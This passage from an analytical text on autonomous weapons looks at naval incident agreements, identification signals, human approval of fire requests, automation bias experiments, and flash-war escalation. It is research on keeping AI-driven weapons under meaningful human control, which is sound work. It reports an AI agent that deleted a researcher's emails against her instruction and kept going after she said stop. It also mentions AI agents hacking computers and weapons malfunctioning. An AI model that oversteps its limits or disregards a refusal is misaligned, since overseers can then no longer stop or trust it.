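Rival navies can't share an identification friend or foe (IFF) key, because the key is meant to tell them apart. They can still agree on a common vocabulary and a list of actions to avoid.

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships regularly shadowed and harassed one another, and in May 1967 the American destroyer Walker collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 was meant to prevent such harassment and collisions. It requires ships to keep well clear of each other, and ships watching another to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Ships in sight of one another must signal their manoeuvres with the flags, lights and sounds in the international rules, or with other signals agreed by the two navies. They may not aim guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, launch objects towards it or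 shine searchlights on its bridge. Aircraft may not simulate attacks on ships. Each side gives notice, usually several days ahead, of activities that could endanger shipping, and the navies meet every year to review what went wrong.

The Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities, which the same two countries signed in 1989, covers four dangers: straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could injure people or damage equipment, disrupting activity in an area both sides have marked for special caution, and interfering with command and control networks in ways that could cause harm. An annex lists the call signs, radio frequencies and set phrases that forces on the spot should use to contact each other, so that a lost pilot does not have to improvise in a foreign language.

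More than 20 navies, including those of the United States and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea at a meeting in Qingdao in 2014. Ships identify themselves by radio, normally on the international calling channel, and can send short coded signals, each with one fixed meaning. Under the code, a prudent captain should avoid pointing weapons or fire-control radars at others, firing anything in their direction, dazzling their bridges or cockpits, and harming people or equipment with lasers. Unlike the two treaties, the code is voluntary. It covers only naval ships and aircraft, so it leaves out the coastguards involved in many of the confrontations in disputed waters.

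China and the United States have a separate set of rules for encounters at sea and in the air, which they still review. Officers from both sides did so in Shanghai in November 2026, according to *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

Clear signals help prevent a collision only if both sides want to avoid one. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. A Soviet ship warned by radio that it had orders to strike them, and Soviet ships then bumped both. Each crew knew who the other was and what it intended. The 1972 agreement covered the high seas, but the two governments disagreed about what foreign warships could do in coastal waters. The disputed line in the patrol boat's strait raises the same problem.

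### What an uncrewed boat can send, understand and obey

The 1972 agreement defines a warship partly by its commissioned commander and disciplined crew, so a government could argue that the rules neither protect nor bind an uncrewed boat. Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, found that all five English-speaking allies they examined class uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some circumstances. The United States, for instance, holds that such craft may make any lawful use of the sea. Fletcher and colleagues conclude that states do not yet agree enough to make this customary international law.

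The collision rules raise a similar difficulty because they require every vessel to keep a proper look-out "by sight and hearing". Fletcher and colleagues suggest that cameras, microphones and an operator on shore might satisfy this requirement, but courts have held that relying too heavily on technology is poor seamanship.

Australia has turned some of these duties into engineering requirements. The Australian Naval Classification Authority (2024) requires that the remote operator of a large uncrewed naval vessel be able to exchange messages with the bridge of a crewed ship if the vessel's missions call for it. The operator must also be able to sound signals in poor visibility and hear those of nearby vessels. Signal lamps and steerable loudhailers are compulsory only if the vessel's missions need them. Vessels with higher levels of autonomy must also have software that can control communication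 systems without the operator.

| Rule | What the patrol boat can do | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Give a name and call sign | Broadcast a recording | It cannot prove that the message is true |
| Answer another ship's radio call | Pass the call to the officer, or recognise set phrases | The link drops, or the caller departs from the set phrases |
| Signal manoeuvres by light and sound | Switch on lights and sound a horn | Reading the other ship's flags and lamps in rain |
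| Keep well clear | Keep a minimum distance | No single distance suits both a narrow channel and open water |
| Do not aim weapons at a passing ship | Keep the gun pointing away | It takes longer to respond to a real attack |
| Do not shine lights or harmful lasers at a bridge | Block the beam in that direction | The software has to know where the bridge is |
| Do not hinder the other ship's manoeuvres | Follow the ordinary collision rules | Recognising what the other ship is trying to do |

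Software can follow most of the prohibitions more easily than it can handle the conversation, because they concern angles, distances and beams, which the boat can measure. A rule against aiming at a passing warship would also have made the boat's night-time approach to the missile boat less threatening, though the captain might still have disliked its speed.

The officer can answer radio calls only while the link to the uncrewed boat is working. If the missile boat calls when the link is down, a recording could reply that the boat is uncrewed, that its operator cannot hear, and that other ships should stay a mile away. This reply is honest and might prevent a collision, but it also tells the neighbour that nobody is supervising the boat and that any jamming is working. A recording that gives only the call sign and the request to stay a mile away hides this, but leaves the missile boat's captain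 waiting for an answer.

States could adapt the 1989 agreement's restriction on interfering with command and control networks into a promise not to jam the link to an armed uncrewed vessel. Both sides would gain, because a state that jams the link leaves an armed vessel unsupervised close to its own sailors. The promise could last through a tense peace, though neither side would keep it in a war.

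### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In the 2021 CNAS report *AI and International Stability*, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre made the broader proposal of an international autonomous incidents agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement and aimed mainly at military systems in the air and at sea. It would set rules of behaviour for autonomous systems, to reduce the risk of accidental escalation and the uncertainty about how far a person intended what a machine did.

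The second aim is new. When a Soviet destroyer cut across an American bow in 1967, the Americans could assume that an officer had chosen to do it, even if they did not know his rank. If the patrol boat does the same, the neighbour cannot tell whether the cause was an order, a software fault or a rule written months earlier. An agreement could give uncrewed vessels a distinctive light or call sign and add set phrases for reporting a malfunction or lost contact with the operator.

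One objection is that a government could ram a ship on purpose and send the phrase for a malfunction to escape blame. The agreement could partly address this by holding a state responsible for whatever its vessels do, so that the phrase could explain an incident but not excuse it. A second objection is that navies like ambiguity. A captain who does not know how an uncrewed boat will react may keep further away from it, and a state that publishes its boats' rules also shows its rivals how far they can push. The 1972 agreement avoided this problem by listing conduct that both navies could see, so neither had to disclose its orders for opening fire. Rules for uncrewed vessels could do the same, although it is less clear whether an adversary could check the limits inside the software.

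No rival navies appear to have signed such an agreement. The nearest thing to a successor is a 2023 American-led political declaration on military AI, in which states pledge, among other things, to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. It does not specify call signs, distances or phrases for a ship's crew to use.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

At the end of a summit on 25 September 2026, the White House announced that the United States and China would set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). The two governments also created a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, which American officials now call "super intelligence". Officials had held a first dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, but that channel did not survive the change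 of administration in Washington, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the direct channel is meant to let the US or China promptly warn the other of a serious incident, as quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state agency Sputnik. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the two governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would count or what should follow a warning. The article also cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

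The planned US-China AI incident channel would most likely be used for incidents such as cyberattacks, rather than incidents involving ships. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country might prompt a warning. Other experts mention an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital, or an incident that affects nuclear command and control. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own companies report such incidents. A drone firing on a patrol vessel would seem serious enough to qualify, but no public rule establishes this. The two militaries might instead handle it through their existing contacts.

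Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said that they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "no major military operation" should begin without a human being, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Even on Bessent's account, the agreement's scope depends heavily on what counts as "major". A burst from an uncrewed boat's machine gun would hardly count, yet a warning channel would be useful for just that sort of event.

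A working channel between the two states would be most valuable in the first hour after an incident. If the patrol boat fired on the neighbour's ship because of a fault, the coastal state could say so, announce that it had recalled the boat and ask for time. This would help only if someone in the neighbouring state answered, knew which officials to alert and had some reason to believe the message. The two states would find it easier to arrange all this before an incident than during one.

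### Signals that should stop an attack

Hospitals, ambulances and medical ships have displayed a red cross or red crescent for generations so that soldiers know not to attack them. The emblem is meant to be seen by people, so a weapon that aims by radar or heat may not detect it, and a hacker attacking a hospital's computers will not see it.

An annex to the Geneva Conventions' 1977 protocol on international armed conflicts lets medical aircraft use a flashing blue light and identify themselves by radar transponder. A 1993 revision added a provision for hospital ships to send their call signs underwater in Morse code, so that submarines can hear them. An autonomous weapon could recognise all of these signals if its designers fitted the right sensors and wrote a rule for each.

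The digital emblem project of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) extends the idea to computers. The ICRC began the project with research partners in Switzerland and the United States and published a report on it in 2022. A hospital would attach a digital mark to its servers or network addresses, and anyone about to attack them could look for it. In a design from the university ETH Zurich, cryptographic signatures let the attacker check that a recognised authority has endorsed the mark. The attacker must also be able to check without being detected, because military hackers will not use a check that warns their target. Internet engineers have since begun work on a common standard.

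The emblem gives protected computers no technical defence. It restrains only attackers who intend to obey the law or whose software is programmed to do so. Critics also worry that criminals could use it to find hospitals. Supporters answer that criminals can already find hospitals easily, while a careful military may have no way of knowing that a particular server holds patients' records.

South Korea's SGR-A1, a sentry gun that Samsung developed in the 2000s for the border with the North, reportedly used a much cruder signal, a spoken password. According to press accounts, it could detect a person by camera and heat sensor and demand the password at about ten metres. If the person did not give it, the gun could sound an alarm or fire rubber bullets or live ammunition. Accounts differ on whether it could fire without human approval, but the manufacturer said that an operator had to decide.

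The password works like IFF for people on foot and has the same weakness, because the gun cannot distinguish an infiltrator from anyone else who fails to give it. A South Korean soldier might have forgotten the password, or be too hoarse or badly wounded to say it. A defector would not know it. In October 2012, for example, a North Korean soldier crossed the border fences and knocked on the door of a South Korean barracks to give himself up. According to press accounts, the gun could also recognise raised arms as surrender, which would be a better signal for a defector because nobody has to learn it in advance. The password could also let an enemy through, since anyone who overheard it could use it until somebody changed it.

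### False signals

If a signal can stop an attack, some people will send it dishonestly. Ships already broadcast false identities. The naval analyst H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that in June 2021 public tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, while webcams showed both in port at Odesa. The tracking system, which merchant ships use to avoid collisions, accepts whatever position and name a transmitter gives, so the neighbour could give its missile boat the name of the morning ferry.

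Some of this deception is legal. The San Remo Manual of 1994, an unofficial but influential statement of the law of naval warfare, allows a warship to fly a false flag until it attacks, but forbids it ever to pose as a hospital ship or as a passenger ship carrying civilians. The 1977 protocol prohibits killing or capturing an enemy by faking protected status, which is called perfidy. The neighbour could still break this rule, but it could not then admit to the trick.

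Signatures like those in the digital emblem can show that a real authority issued a mark, but not that the ship carrying it has no missiles below deck, so the authority also needs a way to withdraw a mark after misuse. Sensors can supply some evidence of misuse, for example by detecting that a marked hospital ship is illuminating other craft with a fire-control radar. A hospital ship that commits harmful acts can lose its legal protection, though normally only after a warning and time to comply. An autonomous weapon would have to give the warning in words that the crew could understand.

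The safest arrangement for the patrol boat is to limit what any outside signal can make it do. Even an unproven claim of protection or surrender can make the boat hold fire and keep its distance. The only outside signal that should make it fire is a code that the officer has authenticated, and another ship's silence should never be enough reason to fire. The neighbour's missile boat could still broadcast a medical call sign to get past. The patrol boat would then follow at a distance, record what it saw and refer the case to the officer. The trick would gain the missile boat the minute or two that the officer needed to look at the camera, or the whole outage if the link was down.

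## The person who gives the approval

When the patrol boat refers a doubtful vessel to the officer ashore, the officer sends a code or refuses to. The log will look the same whether the officer studied the camera picture or sent the code out of habit. Sending the code is a decision rather than a formality only if the officer would have refused had the facts been different.

An overview of AI law and policy, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), sets two similar conditions for oversight. The system's behaviour must respond to the person's reasons, and it must be traceable to someone who understood the system and could influence it. If an officer approves everything, a court could still hold that officer responsible, but the officer's reasons would have had no effect on the weapon.

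### What the approver needs

The approver needs time to look at the evidence. Bode (2025) finds in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* that operators of air-defence systems often have only a couple of seconds to decide whether to authorise fire. Automation has also left them little to do until they must act, so they may not have followed how the situation developed.

The approver also needs information that does not come from the machine making the request. An officer who sees only the words "missile boat" and a score of 0.95 has no way to check them. Several sources can also be wrong together. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Twenty hours into a firefight, radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, and his snipers and machine-gun team both reported enemy movement. He authorised them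 to fire, and they wounded two Rangers. The intercepts may have led everyone to expect an enemy, in which case he had fewer independent reports than he thought.

A refusal has to stop the weapon. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, describes a safety researcher who told an AI agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting her emails anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. A separate chip on the firing circuit would prevent the patrol boat's weapon from firing after a refusal, but it would not help an officer whose commander treats every refusal as timidity.

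Finally, the approver has to know what the machine will do after approval. A code to fire might release one burst, or it might let the boat keep firing until the other vessel stops. The delay between launch and attack matters too. The loitering munitions that Bode examined for use against people can stay in the air for 15 minutes to six hours, so the people below may have moved by the time the approver receives the request.

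### How often people accept bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting advice that deserves trust.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds they judged ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features hidden. In most rounds a "team member" then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and whether the recommendation was right.

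Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, those with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer about 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle 25 per cent and those with the most 16 per cent. A little knowledge seems to have made people more trusting. These figures measure how much people relied on the advice, not how often they made mistakes, because some of the advice was correct.

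*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets took the same test. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the survey respondents in 9.0 per cent. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right; when it was wrong, the adjusted rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the survey respondents.

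Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials. This figure is probably too high, because the number of trials suggests that it includes people whose first answer already agreed with the AI and so had nothing to change. The finding about wrong advice is more reliable, but it does not prove that military training made the difference, because the cadets took the test three years after the public, knew more about AI and had done much better in the practice rounds.

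A harder task gave a far worse result. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked 135 people to carry out simulated drone strikes. Each participant saw eight images in about five seconds, each with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which symbol it had carried. A humanlike robot, which had told participants beforehand that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs, then gave a random opinion, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72 to 54 per cent, little better than guessing.

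Holbrook's participants could check the robot only against their memory, while the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. Although the two experiments count errors differently, this contrast is useful for designing an approval screen, because an officer who can replay the camera footage should be harder to mislead than one who glimpsed the vessel a minute ago.

People reviewing an AI's recommendations can do fairly well when they have a file to check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study of court work, reviewers followed some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that judges followed one tool's recommendations 70 per cent of the time, and that several other studies found that judges often overrode recommendations.

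Yan's own experiment came closer to the work of approving requests. In it, 113 people supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying an airport lounge pass. Participants whose approval was required for every action let 40 per cent of those seven through. Some of the seven were harmless, though, and most people would presumably take more care when approving the use of a weapon.

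People can become worse at catching a machine's errors as the machine becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more errors of automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers have difficulty detecting the errors of a very good system. If the patrol boat has been right 500 times in a row, the officer will probably check the next request less carefully.

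### Two hundred requests an hour

Suppose the coastal state buys a fleet of patrol boats, which together send 200 requests to fire in an hour of heavy fighting. If four approvers share the requests equally and take no breaks, each handles 50. That leaves 3,600 ÷ 50 = 72 seconds per request, slightly more than the Patriot crew had in 2003.

Suppose also that 10 of the 200 requests are wrong. If the approvers catch 60 per cent of these, about the rate in Yan's experiment, they approve the other four. If they are tired or trust the boats too much and catch only 20 per cent, they approve eight. Over an eight-hour shift at the same pace, they would approve 32 wrong requests in the first case and 64 in the second.

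Even at the better rate, with a 60 per cent chance of catching each wrong request regardless of the others, the approvers would pass at least one in more than 99 hours out of 100. To have an even chance of an hour without a wrongful approval, they would have to catch about 93 per cent of wrong requests.

The catch rate is also an incomplete measure, because an approver who refused everything would catch every wrong request. If the approvers also refused 10 per cent of the 190 correct requests, they would block 19 justified shots an hour, some of which might have saved a coastguard crew.

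Real requests would not arrive evenly either. If 20 came in one minute during a mass attack, each approver would have 12 seconds per request. The hourly average would still be 72 seconds, and a report to the defence ministry could truthfully give that figure.

### The Lavender dispute

Lavender is an AI system that the Israeli military used in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants. It was not an autonomous weapon, because people authorised the bombings. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation of how the military used it (Fortune, 2024). In an extract in Longreads (2024), one source said that people often served only as a "rubber stamp", spending about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. According to the extract, early in the war the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists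 without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. The investigation put the system's error rate at 10 per cent (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024).

The Israeli military replied that the computer's data was only advisory and that people still made the key decisions. Its analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that each target meets the definitions in international law, according to a statement that The Conversation quotes.

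Both accounts can be true, because the military described its rule and the sources described what they did. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds them partly consistent, and asks whether anyone analysed and vetted the names again before they reached the team that handled the strike. Kahn and colleagues think the reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect. They cite a later Washington Post investigation and say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

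If Kahn and colleagues are right, a commander had already made the important decision by accepting that level of confidence. An analyst who then spent an hour on each name might have reached the same result. If the sources are right, the check could catch a woman the system had marked by mistake, but not a male civilian. Anonymous testimony and official statements cannot establish how long a typical check took.

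### The American targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the US military revised its joint targeting doctrine, the manual on how its forces decide what to attack, without releasing it to the public. Bloomberg reviewed the text, and NDTV carried its report. The manual says humans initiate actions in current systems, and it foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It says the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tools they use.

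A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This does not contradict the doctrine, which describes the future. But whether the statement is true depends on what counts as "critical" and as "AI", since the Navy's Aegis system already has a mode that fires without approval.

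Moving from approval to monitoring changes what happens to requests that nobody has time to read. Suppose the four approvers get through only 150 of their 200 requests. The other 50 lapse if each shot needs approval, but the boats carry out all 50 if the humans only monitor. On average, two or three of those shots would be wrong. The military argument for the change is that the boats would also carry out the justified shots among them.

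### Must a person approve every shot?

Much of this debate uses the phrase "meaningful human control", which Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British disarmament group, coined in 2013. He wanted people to control individual attacks. They would need enough information about the context, an operator would have to take a positive action, and those who planned and carried out the attack would be accountable for it.

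Heather Roff, who developed the idea with Moyes, argues in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that both supporters and opponents have misunderstood it. In her account it meant the rules and processes that people set up before, during and after a war, including rules on who may delegate authority to whom, and never required someone to pull a trigger for each shot. Nobody has ever had physical control of an arrow or a bomb after releasing it. Roff adds that insisting on a human trigger-puller can lead to more harm, if an army fires an unguided mortar instead of a more accurate autonomous weapon.

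Ordinary military practice supports her view. A commander who sets a weapons control status gives soldiers standing permission to fire and does not expect a radio call before each shot. The 200 requests also support her view, because one set of limits that a commander and a lawyer spent a day on may control a weapon better than 200 approvals that took 72 seconds each.

Critics answer that a soldier with standing permission still looks at the person in front of the gun, while an autonomous weapon has only its sensors and software. They also fear that human control will exist in name only. Bode argues that this has been happening for decades in air defence, where crews kept the power to approve or cancel an attack but lost the time and understanding to use it well, and that states came to accept this reduced control as appropriate without openly deciding to.

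It can also be hard to tell whether a person was involved at all. A UN panel reported that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, to attack autonomously in March 2020. The manufacturer replied that an operator fully performs the weapon's missions, but it had earlier advertised the Kargu-2 as having "both autonomous and manual modes".

Roff and Bode disagree less than this suggests. Bode does not think a person at a button is enough, and wants states to specify each person's role, from a weapon's design to its use. For example, one person's role might be to correct the machine's errors, and another's to slow a decision down. Roff and Bode differ mainly over how far existing military rules and processes can be trusted to maintain real human control.

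Yan's experiment shows one way standing permissions can fail. Some participants wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money, and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 81 per cent of the rules. When the assistant asked them about actions that went too far, they approved 67 per cent, compared with 40 per cent among people who had written no rules. The comparison is slightly unfair, because a "never" rule removed some of the requests that cautious people would have refused. But even counting those automatic refusals, the rule-writers blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach. A commander who marks every action "ask first" likewise sets no limits and postpones the decisions to a busier time.

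Having the officer approve each of the patrol boat's shots makes most sense against vessels and least sense against incoming missiles. The boat should seldom need to fire at a vessel, and when it does, the officer can often take a minute to look.

### Remedies and their costs

The state could limit how many requests the fleet may send. A cap of 100 an hour would give each approver 144 seconds per request. In the example, though, the boats would have to drop another 100 requests, about 95 of them justified. An adversary could also use up the cap with decoys before the real attack. It would be better to buy fewer boats or train more approvers, but a government can do either only before the fighting starts.

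Commanders can also plant false requests to find out whether approvers are paying attention. Software already tests airport security staff this way by adding images of fake weapons to their X-ray screens. Ten planted requests an hour would cut the time for each request from 72 to about 69 seconds. After an eight-hour shift the commander would have 80 results, easily enough to tell a catch rate of 60 per cent from one of 20. The approvers would also see errors more often, which should make them more alert. But they might dismiss a real warning as a test, as some radio stations did with the false alert of 1971. The system must also ensure that approving a planted request can never fire a gun.

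Requiring a written reason makes an approval slower and easier to review. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends requiring a reason for agreeing with the machine as well as for disagreeing. If only refusals needed one, a tired officer would have an incentive to approve. A reason that takes 15 seconds to type leaves 57 of the 72 seconds for looking at the evidence. Officers may also soon paste the same sentence every time. To discourage this, the overview suggests auditing a sample of approvals.

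The overview also suggests asking for the person's own judgement before showing the machine's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) similarly favours combining independent human and AI judgements over giving people the AI's answer as advice. The officer would classify the vessel from the camera picture alone, and the boat could fire only if the two answers matched. But a request to fire reveals the boat's answer, so the officer would have to classify ordinary ferries and fishing boats as well, which takes more time.

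The simplest remedy is a warning. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in a medical setting in which telling people about the risk of AI errors reduced the influence of those errors on them. The officer's screen could display "5 requests in 100 are wrong" instead of "95 per cent accurate", but some officers might then also refuse more of the correct requests.

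A second approver seems to be the strongest remedy, because a wrong request has to get past two people. The table is based on the same assumption of 200 requests an hour, 10 of them wrong.

| Arrangement | Time for each check | Share each person catches | Wrong requests that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four approvers, one check per request | 72 seconds | 60% | 4 |
| Eight approvers, two independent checks | 72 seconds | 60% | 1.6 |
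| Eight approvers, but the second copies the first | 72 seconds | 60% for the first, none for the second | 4 |
| Four approvers, two independent checks | 36 seconds | 35% | 4.2 |

Independent second checks cut the errors by more than half if the state doubles the staff. If the same four people must check every request twice, they have half as long for each check, and the second check helps only if each person still catches more than about 37 per cent of the wrong requests.

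The figure of 1.6 is also optimistic, because two officers who see the same picture will often make the same mistake. At the least, the second officer should not see the first one's answer. In Holbrook's experiment, people became more confident when the robot agreed with them, although its opinion was random.

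## Whether codes slow or stop escalation

A careful officer can keep the patrol boat from firing at the wrong vessel, but the neighbour has its own boats, officers and rules. So even if the coastal state's codes work perfectly, they may slow a crisis without stopping it.

### What a code adds in a crisis

Suppose the patrol boat reports that a missile boat has fired on it. If the patrol boat could fire back by itself, it might do so within two seconds. If it needs a new code, the officer may take five minutes to watch the recording and decide. In that time, the neighbour's navy might call to say that one of its gunners had fired by mistake.

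Burgess Laird, a defence researcher, regards leaders' time to make decisions as the main thing autonomous weapons put at risk. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), he argues that if fighting moves faster than political decisions, leaders can no longer exchange signals or look for a diplomatic way out. Delay also leaves time for a recall to arrive.

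A state can also choose who holds the code for each step. The officer ashore might hold the code for following a vessel, an admiral the code for crossing the disputed line, and a minister the code for firing missiles at a ship. The more serious decisions then go to someone who knows about events outside the strait, such as peace talks that are close to succeeding. But the minister is harder to reach than the officer and knows less about what the camera shows.

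### Limits that both sides can recognise

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that enemies can keep a war limited without negotiating, as long as both can recognise the same stopping place. Such limits work best when they are simple and differ in kind from the alternatives. Each side can understand and check a ban on poison gas, but a rule allowing some gas would leave both guessing how much, where and against whom. In the Korean War, the Yalu River between North Korea and China was such a limit. American bombers mostly stayed south of it, and China did not attack American bases in Japan.

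An authorisation code does not create a limit like this, because the adversary cannot see the code. The captain of the missile boat can see whether the patrol boat crosses the disputed line, but does not know whether it needs a lieutenant's approval or a president's to do so.

The coastal state can still use codes to protect a limit that both sides already recognise. If a faulty boat strayed over the line, the neighbour might conclude that the coastal state had stopped respecting it, and a code can help prevent such accidental crossings. The strictest codes therefore belong at steps the neighbour can observe, such as crossing the line, firing the first shot or attacking a ship with people on board. A code tied to an identification score of 0.95 may prevent mistakes, but the neighbour would not know that the boat had held fire because its score was too low.

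### Why leaders may release the codes early

Waiting for a code can lead to military losses. If a missile will hit a boat in two minutes and approval takes five, the boat is lost before the code arrives. Leaders who expect this can give out the codes beforehand, as Eisenhower did through pre-delegation. Laird expects fear of a sudden attack by autonomous weapons to create pressure to strike first. He thinks that once a war has begun, fear of losing at machine speed could push a state to escalate, possibly even to nuclear weapons.

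Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, raise the same worry about losing quickly, but also think autonomous systems could give countries more time to decide. The patrol boat's missile defences may be an example. If the boat can shoot down an incoming missile by itself, the officer doesn't have to decide within seconds whether to attack the ship that launched it.

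A government may also want its enemy to believe that it has given up control. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, recalls the Cold War image of a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window so that the other driver has to swerve. He also describes Horowitz's imagined version of the Cuban missile crisis, in which President Kennedy programs his ships to fire on any Soviet vessel that tries to run the American blockade. The Soviet leaders could then no longer hope that Kennedy would lose his nerve, but he would also be unable to stop the ships from firing by mistake.

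Some experimental evidence supports this logic. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz found in 2025 that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) returns to the subject. A code held by a cautious minister reduces the danger of accidental war, but it may also make the state's threats less convincing. A state that relies on threats therefore has a reason to release its codes early and tell its enemy.

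In late 2025, Keating took part in a wargame at Stanford University's Hoover Institution in which congressional staff and China specialists played senior Chinese military leaders in a crisis over Taiwan. A naval commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship in the region and fire at threats. The system had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests. All the groups kept it in a mode that required a human order before it fired, however dangerous the crisis became.

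The game's script then had the system malfunction and fire on an American ship anyway, killing some of those on board. The designers wrote the malfunction, so it is not evidence of how often real systems would fail. But it shows a weakness in the players' precaution, which was only a software setting, with no separate lock on the weapons. The players were also in a conference room in Washington, so they did not feel the pressure that might make real leaders release the codes.

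### The flash war argument

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 9 per cent of its value within minutes and recovered in less than an hour. Trading programs had been reacting to one another's sales without anyone intervening. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, Paul Scharre asks whether automated forces could fall into a "flash war" in the same way. In the strait, it might happen like this:

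1. The patrol boat's software mistakes a signal flare for a missile launch, and the boat fires.
2. The neighbour's uncrewed boats detect a real attack and fire back, as their rules allow.
3. The coastal state's other boats detect that fire, which is also real, and join in.
4. By the time anyone finds out about the flare, people are dead and both governments are under pressure to retaliate.

Only the first shot is a mistake. After that, every boat correctly identifies an attack, so better identification would not end the exchange.

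Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a political scientist, made a similar argument in the journal *Survival* in 2017. They were most concerned about swarms of autonomous weapons that watch each other at close range, where a glint of sunlight might look like a rocket's flame. They also noted that the two sides' systems can't be tested together, because neither side will give its software to the other. Grey and Segerie likewise warn in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that weapons that pass their own tests may fail when they interact.

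Others expect competition to push armed forces in this direction. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) argues that AI speeds up war, making it harder for people to keep up and increasing the pressure to hand decisions to AI. It cites a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, a system that America's National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks automatically. According to CNAS, some Chinese scholars use the term battlefield "singularity" for the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to control, and some Americans call such fighting "hyperwar".

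One weakness in the comparison with the stock market is that an exchange can stop everybody at once. In 2010 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in a major futures contract for five seconds, according to American regulators, and prices began to recover soon after trading resumed. In a war, no equivalent body can halt both sides, and the patrol boat's code can stop only that boat.

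The other is that the patrol boat, unlike a trading program, can run out of ammunition. It carries a few missiles, which take time to fly, and its orders limit it to two attacks, so it would drop out of a flash war within seconds. In this respect the limit on attacks is stronger than a code for each shot, because it stops the boat from replying again, while a code may only delay its replies. A fleet of 500 boats with the same limit could still make 1,000 attacks, so a flash war is a greater worry with large swarms, and with cyberattacks, than when two boats meet.

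There is little direct evidence on whether codes slow or stop escalation. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that few people have tested claims about flash wars outside the theoretical literature.

### Two seconds or five minutes

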